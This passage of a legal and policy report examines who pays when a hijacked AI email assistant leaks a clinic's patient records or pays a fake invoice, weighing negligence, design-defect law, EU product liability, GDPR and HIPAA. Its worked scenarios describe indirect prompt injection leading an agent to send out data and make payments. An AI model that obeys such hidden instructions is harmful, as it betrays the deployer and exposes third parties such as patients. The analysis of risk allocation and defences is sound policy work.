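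A vendor's argument about causation is weaker when an attack requires no action by the user. When a bookkeeper falls for a phishing email, the mail filter's vendor can point out that both the criminal and the bookkeeper acted between its mistake and the loss. After a zero-click attack, the AI assistant's vendor can point only to the criminal, whose methods AI vendors test for and report on before they release a model. The vendor also cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a user for clicking, although it can still blame the clinic for how it set up the assistant.

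Removing the user's decision point also makes it harder for a vendor to argue that its software merely supplied information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because it did not want to discourage the spread of ideas. A chatbot that gives bad advice resembles the mushroom guide in some ways, because a person still has to act on the advice, whereas an agent that mails out patient records acts more like a faulty machine.

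Removing the user's decision deprives the vendor of some useful arguments but leaves the two that have protected software companies best, the licence and the economic loss rule. The clinic accepted the same licence whether or not a receptionist later clicked on anything, and its loss is still financial. The patients never accepted the licence, so it does not bind them, but their losses are also likely to be money or distress rather than physical injury.

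### What vendors' terms provide

Anthropic's commercial terms leave customers to decide whether the model's output is fit for their intended use, according to the newsletter secureagentics. Customers must also cover Anthropic's costs if someone sues it over their use of the output. The newsletter describes OpenAI's terms as comparable. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses from an AI agent.

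A duty to evaluate output makes sense for a chatbot, whose user reads the draft before sending it. It fits the clinic's assistant badly, because the product was sold to remove that decision point, and the assistant sent the records out before anyone could evaluate the transfer. The clinic could argue that a court should read the term imposing this duty narrowly, but the court might equally find that the clinic should have evaluated the assistant before switching it on.

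The indemnity could make matters worse. If a patient sued the model's maker, the maker might demand that the clinic, as its customer, pay the damages. The clinic would reply that it never "used" output it did not see. Many clinics buy from a firm that has built its assistant on another company's model. The indemnity would then bind that firm, which may have passed the cost on to the clinic in its own contract. Customers do not always realise this, and secureagentics mentions a chief executive who assumed that the model's provider would be responsible if an agent went wrong.

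Vendors are less confident about claims from outsiders. *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of this uncertainty as it prepared to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company called liability for autonomous AI an open legal question. A contract can shift the cost of a patient's claim to the clinic, but it cannot stop the patient from suing the vendor, and a clinic with 60 staff may not be able to pay a large indemnity.

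### How much care is enough

If a negligence claim gets past these barriers, the court has to decide what a careful vendor would have done. The best-known answer comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the owner should have kept someone on board depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner was careless if it left out a precaution for which

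B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, the comparison is between its cost and the losses it would prevent. Suppose the clinic's vendor has 10,000 customers, each with a 0.5% chance a year of losing $400,000 to hidden instructions. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.005 × $400,000 = $20 million a year

A fix that costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of a loss would prevent $10 million in losses, so the vendor would be careless not to adopt it. For each customer, the fix costs $500 and saves $1,000. If it worked only half as well, it would prevent $5 million in losses, equal to its cost, and the formula would no longer require it.

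The burden includes what the fix costs other people. Suppose the fix requires every clinic to keep a list of approved recipients, which takes an hour of staff time a month. At $50 an hour, that costs each clinic $600 a year and all of them together $6 million. The full cost is now $11 million, and the fix is no longer worth it. A vendor's lawyers would therefore emphasise how much security inconveniences customers, and the clinic's lawyers would look for a less inconvenient version of the fix.

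The number of customers matters too. A vendor with 1,000 clinics would prevent only $1 million of losses with the same $5 million fix, so the formula would not require it. Two vendors could then sell identical assistants without the fix, and only the larger vendor would count as careless. A small vendor can often buy protection from a larger one for much less than it would cost to develop, which makes this result less strange.

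P, the yearly chance of loss, is the hardest number to find. Vendors publish how often test attacks succeed, but P also depends on how often criminals attack and whom they target. The vendor can estimate this from its own logs far better than the clinic can. Juries do not usually work through the arithmetic, so the formula is most useful for showing what the two sides disagree about.

It also treats very different risks as equal. Fifty separate losses a year cost the same on average as a one-in-200 annual chance that a single attack hits all 10,000 customers. But the mass attack would cost $4 billion, and the vendor might go bankrupt before paying most of the victims.

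### Whether a safer design was available

A claim for defective design depends on the product rather than the vendor's conduct. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The legal scholars Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky, quoted in Lawfare, ask whether the manufacturer could and should have chosen another design, given the dangers it could have discovered and the alternatives that were practical.

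This still involves weighing costs against benefits, so the result will often match the Hand formula's. They differ when a vendor tried hard and still sold a badly designed product. Suppose the vendor spent two years testing its assistant but left it able to fetch any web address while reading a stranger's email. The testing would help the vendor answer a negligence claim, but it would be little help against a design claim if blocking unfamiliar addresses would have cost little and prevented the resulting leak.

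The clinic bought a whole assistant, and the vendor could have put the same language model inside software with fewer powers. The vendor therefore can't show that it had no alternative just by pointing out that every language model can be fooled, although that would be a good answer to a complaint about the model alone. To succeed, the clinic would have to identify a specific alternative design, show that it would have prevented this leak, and show that the assistant would still have been worth buying. An assistant that never reads mail from strangers would not qualify, because reading such mail is most of the job.

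A design claim over the false invoice is stronger than one over the stolen records. The assistant could have held any payment to a changed account until an employee confirmed it, which would have taken a few minutes a week. But the clinic lost only money, so the economic loss rule would probably defeat the claim no matter how obvious the improvement was.

California makes part of this easier for claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A claimant can also argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, but courts reserve that argument for products that ordinary people understand from experience. Ordinary consumers don't expect software that summarises mail to send medical records to strangers, though a judge may still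 decide that prompt injection requires expert testimony.

### Selling a flaw that nobody can remove

The difficult case is a vendor that has taken every precaution the Hand formula requires. In the example, the $5 million fix leaves $10 million a year in expected losses. If halving the risk again would cost another $6 million, a careful vendor would not spend it, because it would prevent only $5 million in losses. About 25 clinics a year would still lose $400,000 each, and none could show that the vendor had carelessly omitted a precaution. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

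The clinics could argue that the vendor was careless to sell the assistant at all. The vendor knew that some attacks would succeed, chose to sell it to offices full of confidential records, and made money from each sale. The Hand formula applies to this decision too, and the burden is what everyone would lose if the vendor withdrew the product. If the assistant saves each clinic $3,000 a year after its price, withdrawing it would cost the 10,000 clinics $30 million to prevent $10 million in losses, so selling it would be reasonable. If it saves each clinic only $500, withdrawing it would cost them $5 million, and selling it would be careless.

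This calculation is troubling because the benefits and losses go to different people. The clinics save staff time, while some of the harm falls on patients who had no say in the purchase and may not know the assistant exists. In tort cases, courts normally count harm to strangers in full when deciding whether someone was careful. But if the total benefits still outweigh the total harm, the injured patients recover nothing from the vendor in negligence.

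The vendor would add that it warned its customers, and respectable legal authority supports treating a warning as enough. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier summary of US law, discusses products that nobody can make completely safe, such as the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. A manufacturer that prepares such a product properly and gives a proper warning is not liable just because the product is dangerous. An email assistant is much less valuable than a rabies vaccine, but the reasoning does not depend entirely on saving lives, since a clinic that knows the risk can decide whether the saved time is worth it.

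A patient who agrees to a vaccine also bears its risk, but the clinic's patients got no warning and made no choice. Under the later *Restatement*, a safer design takes priority over a warning where the vendor can reasonably design out the danger. A vendor that could cheaply block transfers to unfamiliar addresses should not be able to leave them open and rely on a warning deep in its manual.

A vendor should be able to rely on a warning only for the risk that remains after sensible design, and only against a customer able to act on it. "The assistant may make mistakes" would not meet that standard. The vendor would need to tell the clinic that text in an email can make the assistant send out anything it can read, and which setting prevents this. Even a good warning does not justify leaving the patients with the remaining loss. In a January 2026 report that secureagentics discusses, the UK's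 data protection regulator doubted that making end users responsible for governing agents would always be workable, and suggested that suppliers may need to build in strong controls before anyone deploys the agents.

### The EU's new product liability law

The European Union has removed several of the barriers that protect American vendors. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) (Directive 2024/2853) replaces a 1985 law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that, after a correction to the text, the directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 law. However, vendors update online assistants constantly, and an update that substantially changes a product, for example by creating a new hazard, counts as placing a new product on the market. An assistant that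 a clinic bought in 2025 could come under the new rules when the vendor gives it the power to make payments.

Software is now expressly a product, whether the customer installs it or reaches it over the internet. Makers of AI systems count as manufacturers, as does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name. A business that develops an agent for its own use may also count as one. If a defective component such as the underlying model causes the harm, the victim can claim the full amount from either the component's maker or the company that built it into the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative.

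The EU's Product Liability Directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A cybersecurity weakness can be enough to make a product defective, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, including by a user who is not concentrating. An employee clicking through an approval prompt without thinking is a natural example, though the directive's own example of inattention mentions only machinery.

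The criminal's involvement does not help the vendor either. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the vendor still owes the victim the full amount. The preamble's example is a third party exploiting a security weakness. In California, by contrast, the vendor might avoid paying the criminal's share of the damages for a patient's distress. The clinic also counts as a third party, so its careless settings would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient. The vendor would have to seek a contribution from the clinic separately, where national law allows it. Only the victim's own fault, or that of someone the victim is responsible for, can reduce the award.

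Vendors have a defence if the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. It would rarely work for prompt injection in general, because vendors have publicly discussed the problem for years and the defence does not cover a known defect that nobody can cure. A vendor might still use it for an unusual route of attack that no expert could have found. The vendor's better argument is that the public is not entitled to expect an agent that resists every attack, so a well-designed agent is not defective when an attack succeeds. Courts will have to decide this, and it is the same hard case discussed earlier.

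Claimants can also prove their case more easily. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the vendor disclose relevant evidence, and if the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, without explaining how the AI works. These rules would help victims of an attack like ShadowLeak, where the only record of the theft may be on the vendor's servers. The vendor can try to rebut these presumptions.

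No licence can exclude or cap this liability towards an injured person. Victims normally have three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. Their right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product went on sale.

### Whether leaked records count as damage

These provisions are of limited use in the clinic's case. The clinic itself cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only human beings. The loss must involve death or personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. The preamble distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, and under it privacy violations and purely economic losses do not trigger liability by themselves.

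The table applies these rules to some possible losses, assuming that the agent was defective and the defect caused them.

| Loss | Can the victim claim? |
|---|---|
| The clinic's $400,000 in costs after the leak | No, because the clinic is not a human being |
| The clinic's $90,000 payment to a criminal | No, for the same reason |
| A patient's embarrassment or worry about leaked records | No |
| A patient's depression after the leak, confirmed by a doctor and needing treatment | Yes, including therapy costs and lost income |
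| Money a criminal takes from a patient using leaked details | Probably not, because it is purely economic |
| Family photographs that a home user's agent deletes | Yes, unless the user can restore them for free |
| Appointment records that the clinic's assistant deletes | No, because the clinic used them for work |

Leaked records are therefore not compensable damage in themselves. A patient has to show that the leak led to a recognised injury, most likely a psychological one. The condition must affect the patient's general state of health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Some patients would meet this test if a stranger had published their psychiatric notes or HIV status, but most of the 4,000 patients in a typical leak would not. The rest would have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves in place and which mainly concerns the clinic's own duties.

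The odd result is that a vendor whose agent deletes one person's holiday pictures may have to pay without proof of carelessness, while a vendor whose agent sends thousands of medical files to a criminal may owe nothing under the same law. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive might have filled some of the gap, but the Commission dropped it in early 2025 (Wolf Theiss, *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026). In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were arguing about whether to bring such rules back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative" (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

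### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which all 27 member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith counted three states that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws and seven that had taken only early steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

Germany's parliament has since scheduled its final vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that month. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls it the country's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Other countries were still behind in November. Wolf Theiss reports that Austria had finished consulting on a draft but had not sent a bill to parliament. Bulgaria had not sent one by 27 November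 either, and its draft would apply retroactively if parliament passed it after the deadline.

Delay matters to victims because one private party normally cannot sue another under a directive until national law provides for it. Courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they may be unable to interpret an old definition of "product" to include an online assistant.

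The national laws will also differ a little, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. Finland will still deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, as the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether that wording is permissible.

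### The Cyber Resilience Act

While the directive concerns compensation after harm, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements that hardware and software must meet before a company sells them. The Act is a regulation, so it applies without national laws, but member states must still organise its enforcement. A committee of the German parliament approved a bill to do so on 14 October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss billigt Gesetzentwurf zu Cyberresilienz-Verordnung* (2026).

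Only some of the Act's duties apply so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and must also inform affected users. These duties cover products already on sale. If criminals were exploiting a flaw in a clinic's assistant, the clinic would have to be told and could switch the assistant off. But the duties would not have required Microsoft to tell anyone about EchoLeak before fixing it, because nobody was known to have exploited the flaw.

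Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products with secure default settings, provide security updates during a support period, and avoid selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Read literally, the last duty is a serious problem for vendors of agents that read mail from strangers, because prompt injection is known and exploitable. But the duty depends on an assessment of the product's risks, so a vendor could argue that it covers specific weaknesses, not a general property of language models. An assistant that can send any file to any address by default would be hard to defend on either reading.

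The Act generally covers online processing that a product needs to function, but not every standalone online service. An assistant delivered as an app connected to the vendor's servers is probably covered, while one the clinic reaches only through a web browser may not be. Where the Act applies, breaching it could help an injured person sue, because a court can presume that a product was defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement.

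### The American debate

American reformers have wanted something similar for decades. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the country's cyber strategy, proposed making the companies that assemble finished software liable for attacks on "known and unpatched vulnerabilities". This would work well for an ordinary flaw that a company has failed to fix. Prompt injection is known but has no complete patch, so agent vendors would be liable for either every successful attack or none, depending on how a court read "unpatched".

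The Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023 went further and promised to develop legislation on software liability. It said responsibility should fall on those "most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes", as quoted in Tidelift's *Software liability changes are coming. Are you ready?*. This excluded end users and the open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. The strategy also promised a safe harbour for companies that develop and maintain their software securely, which would draw on current good practice, including guidance from the standards agency NIST.

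The strategy left many details open. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveyed 123 articles on the subject and found that proposals often hold a vendor liable only if it failed to follow good security practice and a security failure occurred.

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, argues that any approach to liability must define "How buggy is too buggy?" He proposes a minimum standard based on specific flaws, much as a building code forbids particular kinds of bad construction. Those flaws could be drawn from the list of common software weaknesses that the research organisation MITRE already keeps. Above the minimum, a vendor that followed a secure development process would get a safe harbour from liability. According to Livesay (2024), in *Stanford’s Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*, Congress would pass the framework and regulators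 would fill in the details.

Dempsey's plan is appealing because vendors would know the rules in advance. For agents, its value would depend on how regulators worded the minimum. If they banned susceptibility to prompt injection, no vendor could comply. If they instead banned particular designs, such as an email agent that can contact any address by default, vendors could comply immediately. The safe harbour would then cover attacks that succeeded despite a good design. The $10 million of remaining losses in the vendor example would fall on the same people as under negligence.

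Sharma and Zipursky would base a federal law on product liability rather than negligence, partly because it gives companies a stronger incentive to improve security, according to the Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023). A vendor cannot rely on having completed a checklist, since the court examines whether the product was safe. The vendor also has a reason to look for undiscovered dangers that reasonable research would reveal. This suits a technology in which attackers' methods change within months and written standards soon go out of date. The drawback is that a vendor may not learn its design was defective until a jury says so.

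Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agrees that users are badly placed to protect themselves but thinks tort law is the wrong tool. He would rather make companies disclose how they develop their software, building on a 2021 executive order that set security requirements for the government's suppliers. A clinic with someone able to understand this information could use it when choosing a vendor, but disclosure would not help patients after a leak.

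Others worry about safe harbours themselves. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi writes that people who hope following NIST's guidance could count as reasonable care are hoping for a "quick-fix solution". Ohio's 2018 safe harbour for data breach lawsuits relied mainly on NIST standards. Even a good general standard might not be enough for agents, since a company could protect its servers well and still sell an assistant that obeys strangers.

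The objection about innovation is partly about money and partly about opportunistic lawsuits. In R Street's *Software liability*, the analyst Pugh supports secure software but fears a system that people exploit "for financial reasons" and that sets companies up to fail. Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, complains that reformers have focused mostly on what should trigger liability and too little on what happens afterwards. If one flaw affects every customer, a single finding of liability could be ruinous. This is the most convincing version of the objection for agents, because a single malicious email can work against thousands of customers who use the same model. It is a better argument for capping the total a vendor pays, or for compulsory insurance, than for letting vendors pay nothing.

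Musser's own solution is to limit who can sue. He would treat software development more like a profession, in which careless practitioners can owe compensation for purely financial losses, but mainly to their clients. He also objects to proposals covering only flaws that attackers exploit. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused about $10 billion in losses. Most current proposals would not make CrowdStrike liable, because no attacker was involved. In the similarly costly NotPetya attack of 2017, Russian-backed hackers secretly corrupted accounting software made by a small Ukrainian company. The same proposals could make that company liable, even though it almost certainly could not have prevented the attack.

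Musser's approach would be a large improvement for the clinic, which has a contract with the vendor and could sue over its $400,000. The patients have no such contract and would probably get nothing from the vendor. This is a weakness in the approach when the product's whole purpose is to handle other people's information. An email assistant's mistakes often harm people other than its clients, whereas a doctor's mistakes usually harm the doctor's own clients.

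Volunteers who give away open-source software earn no money from it to pay for insurance or damages, and they cannot control how others use it. The 2023 strategy and the EU directive address this in roughly the same way. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects. A vendor that used a free model in the clinic's assistant would still be liable for the model's defects. A family that installs a free agent written by volunteers may have no manufacturer to sue, even if the agent deletes all the family's photographs.

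The Trump administration had shown no particular interest in software liability by late 2025, and Musser thought it would probably take another major attack affecting the government to change that. Attacks by AI agents in 2026 have at least revived interest in Congress. On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They want it to cover the models' users as well as their makers.

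## What deployers owe, and what is left to users

A vendor builds the clinic's assistant, but the clinic decides what to connect it to. The same malicious email could cost the clinic $400,000 or almost nothing, depending on those choices. Data-security law requires organisations to make such choices carefully, and the clinic has this duty even if the vendor was careless too.

### What each setting is worth

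The deployer decides which mailboxes, files and accounts an agent can reach, what it may do without asking, what the system logs, and how quickly someone can stop it. The vendor determines the available settings and their defaults, but only a deployer such as a clinic knows which records its front desk needs on a given morning.

Suppose $80,000 of the clinic's loss goes to investigators and lawyers, and would be the same however small the leak. The other $320,000 goes to notifying 4,000 patients and offering them help such as credit monitoring, at $80 per patient. If the assistant could open only the records of the 200 patients with appointments that week, the loss would fall to $96,000.

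Suppose the assistant can open every record and sends out 50 a minute. An employee who switches it off after an hour protects only the last quarter of the records, while an automatic pause after five minutes protects nearly all of them. Neither measure helps if the assistant can send the whole database as one file, so the clinic should also limit how much the assistant can send in a single action.

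| The clinic's settings | Records sent out | Patients to notify | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All records open, no limits | 4,000 | 4,000 | $400,000 |
| All records open, employee stops it after an hour | 3,000 | 3,000 | $320,000 |
| All records open, automatic pause after five minutes | 250 | 250 | $100,000 |
| Only this week's patients open | 200 | 200 | $96,000 |
| All records open, 200 sent out, no logs | 200 | 4,000 | $400,000 |

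The last row assumes that a clinic without logs has to treat every record as stolen. Logs would save $304,000 here, even though they don't prevent leaks. They matter less to a clinic that has restricted the assistant's access, because the assistant cannot have leaked records it could not open.

A $5,000 limit on payments without approval would have stopped the $90,000 transfer for the false invoice. A criminal could get around it with 18 invoices for $5,000 each, so the clinic also needs a daily limit or a hold on payments to new accounts.

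The clinic should not let the agent decide when a payment needs approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies co-wrote, recommends that designers or operators make that decision. It also recommends keeping agents from altering their own logs.

Settings that are safe at first can become unsafe later. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only on the first day. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

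Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, suggests a minimum in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). Under its "Rule of 2", borrowed from browser security, an agent should not do all three of these things without supervision: process uncontrolled outside material, access sensitive information and act automatically. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email and concludes that a configuration with all three, which the clinic's assistant has, "should not be allowed".

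The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it covers any automatic action, including rewriting files or the agent's own memory, not only sending data out. It protects money less well than data. An agent that reads strangers' invoices and pays them, but cannot open sensitive files, might satisfy the rule and still lose $90,000.

### What "appropriate" security means

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, and the likelihood and severity of harm to the people concerned. This test is close to the Hand formula, except that a regulator can enforce it before anyone has suffered a loss.

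The EU's Court of Justice explained how the test works after hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. In *VB v. Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), it held that a successful break-in does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate, and it cannot avoid paying compensation merely because a criminal caused the damage. The court also accepted that a person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. A European patient could therefore claim against the clinic for distress that the EU's product liability directive would not make the vendor pay for, but would have to prove the distress.

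Regulators regularly fine organisations over attacks by outsiders. The compliance company Dastra reports that in January 2026 the French regulator fined two telecoms companies, Free Mobile (€27 million) and Free (€15 million), for inadequate protection of subscribers' data. The law firm CMS's *Enforcement Tracker Report 2026 Executive Summary* (2026) lists insufficient security as a major reason for GDPR fines, particularly after cyber incidents.

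An Italian case is closer to the clinic's because the attackers used deception. According to Tassone (2026), Italy's authority fined the telecoms operator Wind Tre €1.715 million in July 2026 over security deficiencies, after people posing as support staff got into its systems. A clinic can therefore hardly expect leniency because its software treated an impostor's message as genuine.

In the United States, HIPAA's security rule requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for electronic health records. Two of its requirements fit agents well. A clinic must limit access to the people "or software programs" that it has given access rights, and it must be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold patient data. It must also analyze the risks thoroughly. A clinic that connected an assistant to every record without updating this analysis would have trouble defending itself,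 even if HIPAA had no specific rule about agents yet.

In *M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), a federal appeals court held that the rule required the hospital to have a mechanism for encryption, but not one that worked every time. The court threw out a penalty of about $4.3 million over a stolen laptop and two lost memory sticks, none of them encrypted. It also read "disclosure" as requiring an affirmative act, and losing a laptop is not one. The clinic's assistant did actively send the records, but the clinic could answer that the act was the thief's, so the dispute over whose act it was affects health-privacy penalties too.

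The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits elsewhere. Patients cannot avoid a leak by an assistant they have never heard of, so the avoidability part of the test is easy to meet.

In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), an appeals court confirmed that the FTC can use this power against poor data security, after hackers had broken into a hotel group's systems three times. *LabMD v. FTC* (2018) concerned a medical laboratory where an employee had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 people. Another appeals court rejected the FTC's order in that case because it required reasonable security without specifying what the laboratory had to do. An enforceable order about an agent would probably have to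 name particular settings.

### The clinic's responsibility for its staff

If the employee who set up the assistant carelessly gave it every patient's record, the clinic is vicariously liable, because configuring office software is part of the employee's job. The clinic may also have been careless itself if it gave the task to an untrained person and had nobody check the result.

California's AB 316 bars the clinic from arguing in its defence that the assistant acted autonomously. Hancock (2026), in *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, points out that the bar applies even if the deployer had little insight into how the model worked. He advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, since their remaining defences depend on showing reasonable care. Texas's AI law, which took effect on the same day, focuses instead on intentional misconduct.

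European regulators take a similar position to California's. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*, guidance from Spain's AEPD states that what an agent does with personal data remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys it. Ashurst's *Data Bytes 65* (2026) reports that Britain's competition authority holds businesses responsible for whatever their consumer-facing agents do.

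### Telling people about a leak

Under the GDPR, an organisation must normally report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. HIPAA requires a clinic to notify patients as soon as it reasonably can, and within 60 days at most. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the clinic must also notify the US Department of Health and Human Services within that time, and usually the local media.

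These deadlines start when someone learns of the leak, but an agent can leak data without anyone knowing. HIPAA solves part of this problem by counting from the day the clinic would have discovered the leak with reasonable diligence. A clinic that never checks its assistant's logs may therefore miss the deadline before it learns of the leak.

HIPAA also presumes that improper access to records is a reportable breach unless the clinic shows a low probability that anyone has compromised the data. The clinic can rarely show this without logs, so the table includes its cost of notifying all 4,000 patients. If the only useful logs are on the vendor's servers, as they could be after an attack like ShadowLeak, the clinic needs a contract that gives it quick access to them.

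### Whether regulators have applied these duties to agents

Data protection authorities have explained how the law covers agents, but none appears to have fined an organisation because a stranger hijacked its agent. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in a January 2026 report that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. Its examples of poor practice include connecting an agent to databases it does not need and having no way to monitor or stop it. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* cautions that the report is not formal guidance.

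In May the ICO named indirect prompt injection among the threats organisations should defend against, according to Digital Watch's *ICO warns organisations about growing AI cyber threats*. Kiteworks' *The ICO Just Made AI Security a UK GDPR Article 32 Duty* treats this as an existing legal duty. Kiteworks sells security products, and a blog post cannot change the law, but its reading is sound in substance because Article 32 already covers foreseeable risks, and a clinic can no longer claim that indirect prompt injection is unforeseeable.

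The first agent-related breach reported to the AEPD involved an attacker's agent, not one the company had deployed. According to Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, the agent logged in to the company's network, found a flaw, changed personal data and reached invoices. The AEPD's deputy director warned that this account came from the company's own notification and needed further analysis.

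Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies in the EU. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, raises concerns about agents connected to private messages and health data. It reports that several companies have promised not to train AI models on private communications. The DPC secured no equivalent promise about protecting agents from attack, and is still assessing other problems with them.

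Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that US FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson has suggested that the agency's existing authority over undisclosed data breaches could extend to AI developers. But in 2024 he dissented from a case against the AI writing service Rytr, arguing that a provider is not liable merely because someone could misuse its product. If he looks mainly for knowledge and control, a company that gave its agent excessive access may be an easier target than the model's maker. Brinsa stresses that no rule or court decision yet supports Ferguson's remarks.

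### How guidance becomes a standard

The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) dates to 1 May, is stricter than most businesses would like. It tells organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would do, or whether the task is needed at all. Taken literally, the restriction to non-sensitive tasks would rule out the clinic's assistant, because patients' mail is sensitive however carefully the clinic limits the software.

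The guidance is not law, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. But a patient's lawyer could use it to show that the clinic should have known of the danger and that practical precautions existed. An expert witness might testify that a careful clinic would have followed it. The clinic could reply that very few clinics follow it.

That reply is weaker than it sounds. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned the crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A court could similarly find that clinics should block transfers to unknown addresses even if most do not. It would be less likely to hold that no clinic may use a mail agent, because giving up the agent is a much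 greater burden.

Guidance can also gain legal force more directly. A 2021 amendment to US health-privacy law requires regulators to consider, when setting penalties, whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices, including NIST's, for the previous 12 months. In February 2026, NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which according to ExecutiveGov includes research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury thinks this work may lead to guidance that influences what buyers demand of suppliers and possibly what supervisors expect of regulated companies. A small clinic might first learn of such guidance when a hospital partner asks about it on a form.

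Singapore's IMDA published a governance framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers in advance, keep named people accountable for it, and help end users act responsibly. This advice gives deployers steps to take before a loss, but it is unfair for a deployer to use it later to pass the loss on to its staff.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, calls agent security a "shared responsibility". It makes developers responsible for defending models against prompt injection, and deployers responsible for restricting access, watching for odd behaviour and keeping logs. It also gives some responsibility to companies that supply tools and to the websites and merchants that agents deal with. Users decide what to use an agent for, and the Forum notes that the possible damage grows with the permissions they grant.

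This list is a useful guide to who can do what, but it does not settle who should pay. The Forum's members also benefit if other people carry more of the responsibility. The AEPD is blunter and lists shifting all responsibility to users or supervisors as a threat in its own right. In its view, users and supervisors can have clearly assigned duties within limits, but these never replace the organisation's own care in choosing and designing the system.

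### PocketOS: a loss without an attacker

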